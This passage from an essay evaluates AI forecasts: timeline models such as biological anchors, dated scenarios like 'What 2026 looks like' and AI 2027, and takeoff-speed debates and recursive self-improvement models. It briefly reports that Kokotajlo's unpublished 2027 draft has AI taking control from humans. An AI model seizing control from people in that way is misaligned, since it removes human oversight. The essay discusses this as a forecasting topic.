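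Two famous cases can't show how often experts are this wrong, because people remember them for how soon the breakthrough came. Yudkowsky accepts that many people said "fifty years" when it was fifty years. He argues that people also said it when a breakthrough was close, which makes the forecast as uninformative as a finance minister's promise to defend a currency peg.

One of his readers compares the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Likewise, someone who gives powered flight a constant 2% chance each year should expect to wait fifty years, while giving it a 4% chance of arriving within two. Wright's estimate may therefore have been reasonable, but it was useless as a warning.

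The essay gives no date for AGI, so it can't be wrong about one. It predicts that informed people will still disagree about the date shortly before AGI arrives. They do still disagree. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes forecasts that mostly range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But informed people would probably also disagree if AGI were decades away, so the current disagreement tells us little.

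Yudkowsky got his best evidence by asking for a dated forecast. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading. The best systems at the time scored between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a new method reached about 70%. The forecast held, but the researchers had been much less sure about the next two years than about the next several decades.

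### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a numerical model of when AI would become transformative. She defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The world economy would then double every two and a half years, instead of about every twenty-five.

Her method had four main steps:

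1. Estimate how much computation developers would need to train such an AI. Cotra made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. The main ones started from the computing capacity of a human brain. The most extreme counted every calculation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, about $10^{45}$ operations.
2. Weight the guesses by how plausible they are, to get a probability for each amount of computation.
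3. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, from trends in spending and in the price of computing.
4. Project how fast better methods will reduce the computation needed, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then roughly the probability that the amount needed is within reach by that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

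The strange anchors got most of the attention, but the growth rate mattered more. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ operations to train. Suppose that transformative AI needs $10^{12}$ times as much. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) would grow by 3.6 times a year, while later data put the figure at 10.7. The time needed to close the gap is

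$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}.$$

Starting from 2020, the slower rate gives a date of 2042 and the faster rate gives 2032. (The full model was more complicated and gave a later median.) If the amount needed were a thousand times larger, the date would be only about five years later at the slower rate and three years later at the faster one.

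Nearly all of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought progress on a transformative system would be slower. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the study had used an easy one.

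Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, so her readers knew where it was weakest. At least one critic pointed to that passage. When another analyst put the newer growth figures into an updated version of the model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacked the whole approach. It opens with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected AGI for about 2010. Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find new ways of building AI that would make calculations about existing methods irrelevant. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find something better first. He gave few numbers, although he had once accepted a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

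According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change of method had happened by early 2026, and progress still came mostly from more computation. But it says Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI earlier than Cotra did, because he had also allowed for existing methods succeeding quickly. So his undated argument got the direction of her error right, but nobody could have used it to work out which of her numbers to change or by how much.

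It is too early to say that the original forecast failed, since 2052 is a long way off, but the data have shown that one of its inputs was wrong. The model also seems to have been overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as the typical forecast made in early 2026 predicts, partly because it used single values for important but very uncertain quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

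Cotra revised her own forecast long before most of this evidence was available. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had originally pictured an AI that could do almost any job a remote worker can do. She changed her forecast mainly because she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers could soon build AI that could do the other jobs. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

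Because Cotra gave probabilities, readers could check whether they were consistent. One pointed out that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2036, her figures implied a 23% chance that it would arrive in the next four years (15 of the remaining 65 percentage points). Another objected to a seemingly unjustified bump in probability in the years before 2026, and Cotra agreed that her number for 2026 looked a bit too high.

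### A story for every year to 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forward because most stories are written backwards from an ending. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

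The table compares some of his main claims with what happened. It draws on the essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and Collier's (2026) interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
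| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | An AI did so in 2022, though its opponents didn't know it was one |
| Developers get better answers by running models for longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Broadly right |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate political territories | 2024–26 | Mostly wrong |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Broadly right |

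A more systematic check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rated 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share rated right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, as you would expect if each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. Technical predictions did better than predictions about society.

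These grades are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and decided what counted as a prediction. The 35 predictions included "The hype is building," for example. But the grader also rated how difficult each claim was, so a forecaster gets little credit for predicting what everyone expected. The claims judged most impressive included one about the amount of computation used in the largest training run of 2024.

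Grading each claim separately also avoids the problem that detailed stories almost never come true as a whole. If each of the 35 claims had an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.04%. Kokotajlo told Collier that he sees stories as an addition to ordinary forecasting. He also thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Kokotajlo's essay is probably the best evidence that a dated story can foresee changes in AI. It described the steps from text predictors to chatbots and then to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the right order and at about the right time. But we hear about this essay because it did well. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such stories, so a fairer test would grade every story from the workshop in the same way.

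The essay also stops just before its sudden change. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes control from humans. He had not published that part because he found it difficult to write. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI to take more than twenty years had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading. The essay's good record comes from the years before the sudden change, so it doesn't show that he was right about the change itself.

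### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional American company automates coding and then AI research, which leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by the end of 2027. Unlike the 2021 essay, the scenario came with numerical models, including one for when AI would automate coding.

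The dates in AI 2027 were not everyone's best guess. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He thinks a detailed story is useful even if it is unlikely, because it gives people a specific hypothesis to examine.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). It compared how fast each quantity had changed with the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, about six months after publication, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

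Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, though the results varied a lot:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- AI had sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.
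- Most of the claims in words were on schedule. Agents were impressive but unreliable, for example, and few people used the ones meant as personal assistants.

The authors used the 65% to calculate new dates. The scenario's year of rapid change begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

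The authors could not have made this calculation from an undated scenario. They could have said only that AI was getting better at coding and that companies were earning more from it, which would have been consistent with a scenario set in either 2027 or 2045.

But people can still dispute the grade of a dated forecast. The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computation. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors also graded their own work, and some of the claims made in words were easy to get right. They admit that one, about companies giving their models written rules, was already true when they published.

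Because of an error, the original published graph also showed faster progress than a central forecast from the authors' model. METR's task horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's forecast but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. One reader later asked Kokotajlo when the scenario's first two AI systems were supposed to come out, because the website and a widely shared graph seemed to give different dates.

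In 2025, the blogger titotal made a more basic criticism, arguing that the shape of the curve in the coding model largely determined its dates. In one version of the model, each doubling of the task horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, an infinite number of doublings takes only 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, wherever it starts. The table shows the time needed to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) under this assumption and under steady doubling.

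| Task horizon at the start | Each doubling 10% faster | Every doubling takes five months |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 27 months | 37 months |
| One minute | 38 months | 66 months |
| One second | 43 months | 96 months |

With the accelerating curve, starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the forecast arrival by only 16 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the modellers' choice of curve and hardly at all on what AI can do today. The modellers may have good reasons to expect acceleration, but a precise date from such a model is less well supported than it looks. The AI Futures Project has since built a new model.

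The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). He defines this as the point when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, the project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

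As with the 2021 essay, all the graded claims cover the period before the rapid change. The authors did not expect to know by the end of 2026 whether that change would begin in 2027, but they gave numbers to check by then, including $55 billion in annual revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion for the leading company.

### Probabilities that missed

Some of the clearest misses came from people who gave both dates and probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores were 1.91 and 1.67, where the worst possible score is 2. On this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the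 experts 24.6%.

The four results are not independent, because faster general progress would improve all of them at once, so they may be closer to one large mistake than to four. They are still a serious problem for the view that good forecasters with resolvable questions will catch fast change. People with excellent records on world politics had thought this fast change very unlikely. But because they had given numbers, everyone could see how wrong they were.

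Forecasters have also expected too much. In a survey about AI in 2025, people predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. But the same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that leading AI companies earned, according to the AI Futures Project.

Forecasts of AGI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an essay, Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans within 121 years. Others who were asked about every "task" instead gave 44 years. A reader of the essay suggested that the first group gave later dates because they had just answered questions about increasingly difficult occupations. Either way, a survey can produce an exact year even if the respondents have no clear view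 of when AGI will arrive.

Short-range forecasts with clear tasks are easier to learn from. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence chose five areas and named two tasks in each. It gave AI an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked the results in mid-August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
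|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player of a newer game after 50 hours: not done |
| Organising events | Plan a child's party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent text game: not done |
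| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem of 2026: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

The blog concludes that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but its probabilities could still be right. They imply that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. Completing one more easier task and the mathematics paper would match those totals exactly.

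The mathematics paper also shows that a dated question can still be ambiguous. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. The forecaster had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and considers the prediction "beaten in spirit", though a strict judge could disagree.

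Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term more precisely, so that people could tell whether the prediction had come true, and gave it a chance of about 6%. According to the post, Anthropic deserves some credit for making a prediction at all, but ideally would also have made predictions for the time before then, so that readers could see earlier whether AI was on course.

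### Official scenarios and slow adoption

Governments have mostly used sets of scenarios that all look ahead to the same year but don't date the events along the way. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, without probabilities. In one, "AI Disappoints", the best systems have only just moved beyond advanced versions of 2023's generative AI, and many businesses struggle to use them. In another, a company launches a system it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim.

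The first of these scenarios already looks too slow about what AI can do, given the mathematical results of 2026, but it could still be right about businesses. None of the five can be shown to be too fast yet, because 2030 is more than three years away and the scenarios don't say how far AI should have come by 2026. If they had included such milestones, officials could now use them as the AI Futures Project used its own scenario.

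In 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described four trajectories to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Like the city council's four stories, they cover nearly every outcome, so as a forecast they show only that the range is wide. That is still useful to a government that has planned for just one of them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to most of these forecasts for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is slow because organisations have to redesign jobs, satisfy regulators and find out what they can safely hand over to AI. Factories, for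 example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around the new motors.

Some of the evidence supports them. In August 2026, AI could solve the hardest Olympiad problem but was still far from being able to organise a wedding, which takes reliability and judgement over many weeks. The AI Futures Project notes in its grading that early-2025 AI tools made experienced programmers slower in a randomised trial. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

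Other evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had underestimated adoption. His essay described hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026, and he puts the real number in the billions. But talking to a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a company around one, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right even if these figures are accurate.

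Their argument also affects what an AI timeline should measure. Cotra's definition requires much faster economic growth, while the automated coder requires only that one company prefers its AI to its engineers. If adoption takes decades, the automated coder could arrive in 2028 and the faster growth in the 2050s, and both forecasts would be right. But "decades" is vague, and Narayanan and Kapoor could make their view easier to test by forecasting how much of some common kind of work, such as bookkeeping, companies will have handed over to AI by 2030.

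## Forecasts of how suddenly AI would advance

People who agree about when AI will match human researchers can still disagree about how long it will then take to far exceed human ability. Some expect days or months, while others expect decades.

The oldest argument for a sudden takeoff, in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), has no equations. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

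Good did give a date for the first such machine, saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. *I. J. Good*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI's online list of AI predictions, records this as a failure. His wording covers any probability above 50%, so his Brier score is between 0.5 and 2. He expected the explosion only once the machine existed, so the miss doesn't count against that part of his forecast, which nobody has yet been able to test. "Explosion" could also mean a change that takes a week or one that takes ten years.

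In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly, while Hanson expected more gradual progress. They disagreed partly about what intelligence is. *Foom & Doom 1*, a more recent defence of a sharp takeoff, argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't discovered yet, and offers the human brain as proof that one exists. If so, whoever discovers it could suddenly have a much more powerful kind of AI. A leap is harder to explain if ability comes instead from thousands of separate improvements.

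The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In Kokotajlo's summary, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These classes don't define when a takeoff starts or ends. They also don't show whether progress is continuous, because AI could improve very fast without ever making a jump. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats continuity separately in its textbook.

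### Four years before one

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to make the dispute testable. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than the world economy has had in modern history.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought developers would build very powerful AI some years before they built incredibly powerful AI. The earlier systems might raise economic growth to 50% a year, for example. But he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In an exchange the two published in 2021, Yudkowsky disagreed that takeoff would be slow. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until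 the end.

For the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. So a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would have no precedent in the last 5,000 years. Both earlier cases depend on very rough estimates of prehistoric output, though, and nobody then had a technology that could improve itself.

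World output may also be a misleading measure of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually for years while still a tiny part of the economy, and then seem to transform it all at once. One reader of the post replied that this depends on how fast AI output grows. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. The table holds human output constant at 1.

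| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.00 | 98% |
| 5 times | 0.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 0.125 | 12.5% |

If AI output triples each year, a little growth in the human economy is enough to complete the four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the takeoff counts as fast. But in every row, AI output grows at a constant rate, with no jump.

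*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes a more serious objection. AI might bring the world to a point of no return before economic growth speeds up, and then the result of the test would come too late to be useful.

The test also works poorly as a bet. In the comments on his own post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on it, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. Yudkowsky would collect only once the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four more years of progress.

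### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky also found a question that would resolve sooner. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the Olympiad in which it won gold. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

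In July 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. But the wording had caused trouble. Christiano explains in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page for that market, that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the contest.

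Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. A reader who had thought the two theories equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky's a 67% chance. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor, and the reader would have given his theory a 52% chance. Both men did poorly on the question, with Brier scores of 1.41 for Yudkowsky and 1.69 for Christiano.

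Even a ratio of 2 probably overstates how strong the result is as evidence about takeoff. Christiano wrote beforehand that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether trends continue, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It also had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He still expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. One commenter thought the odds should change by only about 5%.

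Five such questions with independent results, each with a ratio of 2, would turn even odds into 32 to 1. Christiano believed that many questions bore more directly on takeoff, but the two couldn't find one on which they disagreed. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world.

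Both theories share a weakness as forecasts. They describe how AI would transform the world but imply little about the next few years, so the two men had to guess the probability of a medal separately. After the result, one reader admitted losing track of which models had produced the disagreement.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster who trusts neither theory could start with a base rate. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, including building heights and the speed of transatlantic messages.

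The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, the best result five years ago was 600 units, and results had been improving by 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800 units. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the invention came 95 years early.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of which were of more than a hundred. Many of these came from noisy or sparse data, where a large departure from the best-guess trend isn't very surprising. Only 14 of the large jumps were clear departures from the earlier trend, and just ten events had caused them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten:

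- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental ballistic missiles
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

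About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps, but the trends covered long periods, so the average rate was only about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a particular trend would have about a 1% chance of such a jump within ten years, and someone who followed 50 independent measures of AI over that time would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one. As with the ten currency pegs, a prediction that some measure will jump is much more likely to be right than a prediction that names the measure.

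The true rate for technology in general is probably lower than 0.1%. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many of them in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora, and then chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. The researchers therefore treat their result as a loose upper bound. Grace also judged for herself which jumps were clear. She expects some errors in the data but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

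Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Chess ratings rose so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth, and nobody in those fields was using AI to do the research.

Some of the jumps were predictable. To cross the Atlantic without power for most of the flight, a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace notes that an observer in the 1950s could have seen that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and predicted the jump. Extrapolating from past transatlantic speeds would have missed it, but a forecaster could have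 predicted it from the trend in rocket speeds and some physics, without a scenario.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the pace of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

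### Jumps that depend on the measure

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a straight line or a steady percentage growth rate, it came about 400 years early. But the size of British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. For the same ship and the same data, the size of the jump depends on what the researcher counts as normal progress.

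Whether an advance looks sudden depends just as much on which quantity people measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per kilogram, but they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

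The Mathematical Olympiad shows how this can happen with AI. The contest has six problems, and a gold medal usually requires solving four or five. Suppose an AI needs to solve five and has the same independent chance of solving each problem.

| Chance of solving each problem | Average number solved | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 11% |
| 70% | 4.2 | 42% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 89% |

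The average number solved rises by 1.2 in every row. Someone who follows only gold medals sees almost no change at first and then a rapid rise. Because the contest is held once a year, the record will show a single switch from "no" to "yes". AI reached silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before gold. Christiano had said in advance that he wouldn't change his views over a silver medal, so his question left out that intermediate step.

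The choice of problems adds more noise. A former contestant who has helped choose problems for a similar competition told Christiano that a specialised program might have solved five of the six 2015 problems largely by brute calculation, without coming close to solving the sixth. An AI could therefore appear to leap ahead in a year when the problems happened to suit it. A forecaster who wants to detect sudden progress should choose a measure that can also record gradual progress, and do so before seeing the results.

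### A model of the last stretch

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson estimates how much more effective computation the later AI would need than the earlier one, and how quickly developers would get it. In his model, AI speeds up its own improvement as it takes over more of the research.

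Suppose that the second AI in the report's definition needs 10,000 times as much effective computation as the first. If effective computation grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, the recent rate according to Astral Codex Ten, developers need 3.9 years to get from the first to the second. If AI doubles the pace of progress halfway through, they need 2.9 years.

Davidson's own best guess was also about three years, with far superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The post compares this progress to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the slope is still very steep. Three years would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, although many people have called it slow.

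Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson also put the chance of a takeoff of less than three months at about 10%, less than a year at 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%. He warned that these numbers weren't robust. He was counting from when AI could do 20% of all cognitive work. He expected a slower takeoff if he counted from when AI could do 20% of AI research, because he thought AI would automate that research first.

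This forecast is a big improvement on the word "explosion" because it defines a start and an end and gives a probability for each length of time between them. But nobody can score it until AI has reached both points, and people may well disagree about when AI "could readily" do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

### When feedback becomes an explosion

Machines that design better machines may or may not lead to an explosion, depending on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Good assumed that they must. Suppose AI does all the research and a doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research. Progress then keeps its pace only if each doubling of total research effort yields at least one more doubling of efficiency. The table shows three possibilities, each starting with a doubling that takes 12 months.

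| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Months needed for each successive doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the first row, AI keeps improving itself forever, but progress still slows down. In the last row, an infinite number of doublings fits into about 41 months. No real system can double infinitely many times, so some limit would have to stop the doublings, but the AI might become extremely capable first.

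Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for a world in which AI does only part of the research. They multiply three quantities:

1. **The return to research**, or how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the hardest to measure.
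3. **The effect of efficiency on AI's capabilities.** They put it at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance from the research group Epoch AI.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even when people add no more staff or chips. With the estimates above, the second quantity has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Doubling efficiency would then add 4.5 points, which would roughly double research effort and so double efficiency again.

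Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to calculate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and the feedback would fade. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way. However, the 9% seems to be rising, and they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

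That conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain input, the yearly growth in efficiency. Their paper cites estimates ranging from 2.5 times at the largest scale to 10 times for the whole process of building a model. If everything else stayed the same, the slower rate would raise the threshold to 18% and the faster one would lower it to 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

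The 9% is uncertain too. It comes largely from people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which range from 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers to about 4 times in an Anthropic document. A second method, based on company spending, makes the threshold look harder to reach. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would need to spend about half of their research budget this way to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from older models.

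### Accelerations that stop or stay narrow

Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the three quantities can change. AI may speed up one part of the work but not another. Suppose that two processes each take half of the computing needed to build a model. If AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only to 50.5% of what it was. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion and then stall, unless AI began to improve the other process too. A shortage of good data, human judgement or computing for experiments could have the same effect.

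AI might also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Programs can easily check whether a piece of code runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks millions of times. Checking whether a business strategy or a medical treatment works takes much longer. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly questions the common assumption that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within months of that automation.

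The condition shows more clearly than Good's story which facts matter, but like the undated model of a currency run, it gives a threshold without a date. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the missing figures, including how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI. A forecaster could then add a date, for example by asking whether the 9% will exceed 15% by the end of 2027.

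### Whether progress has already sped up

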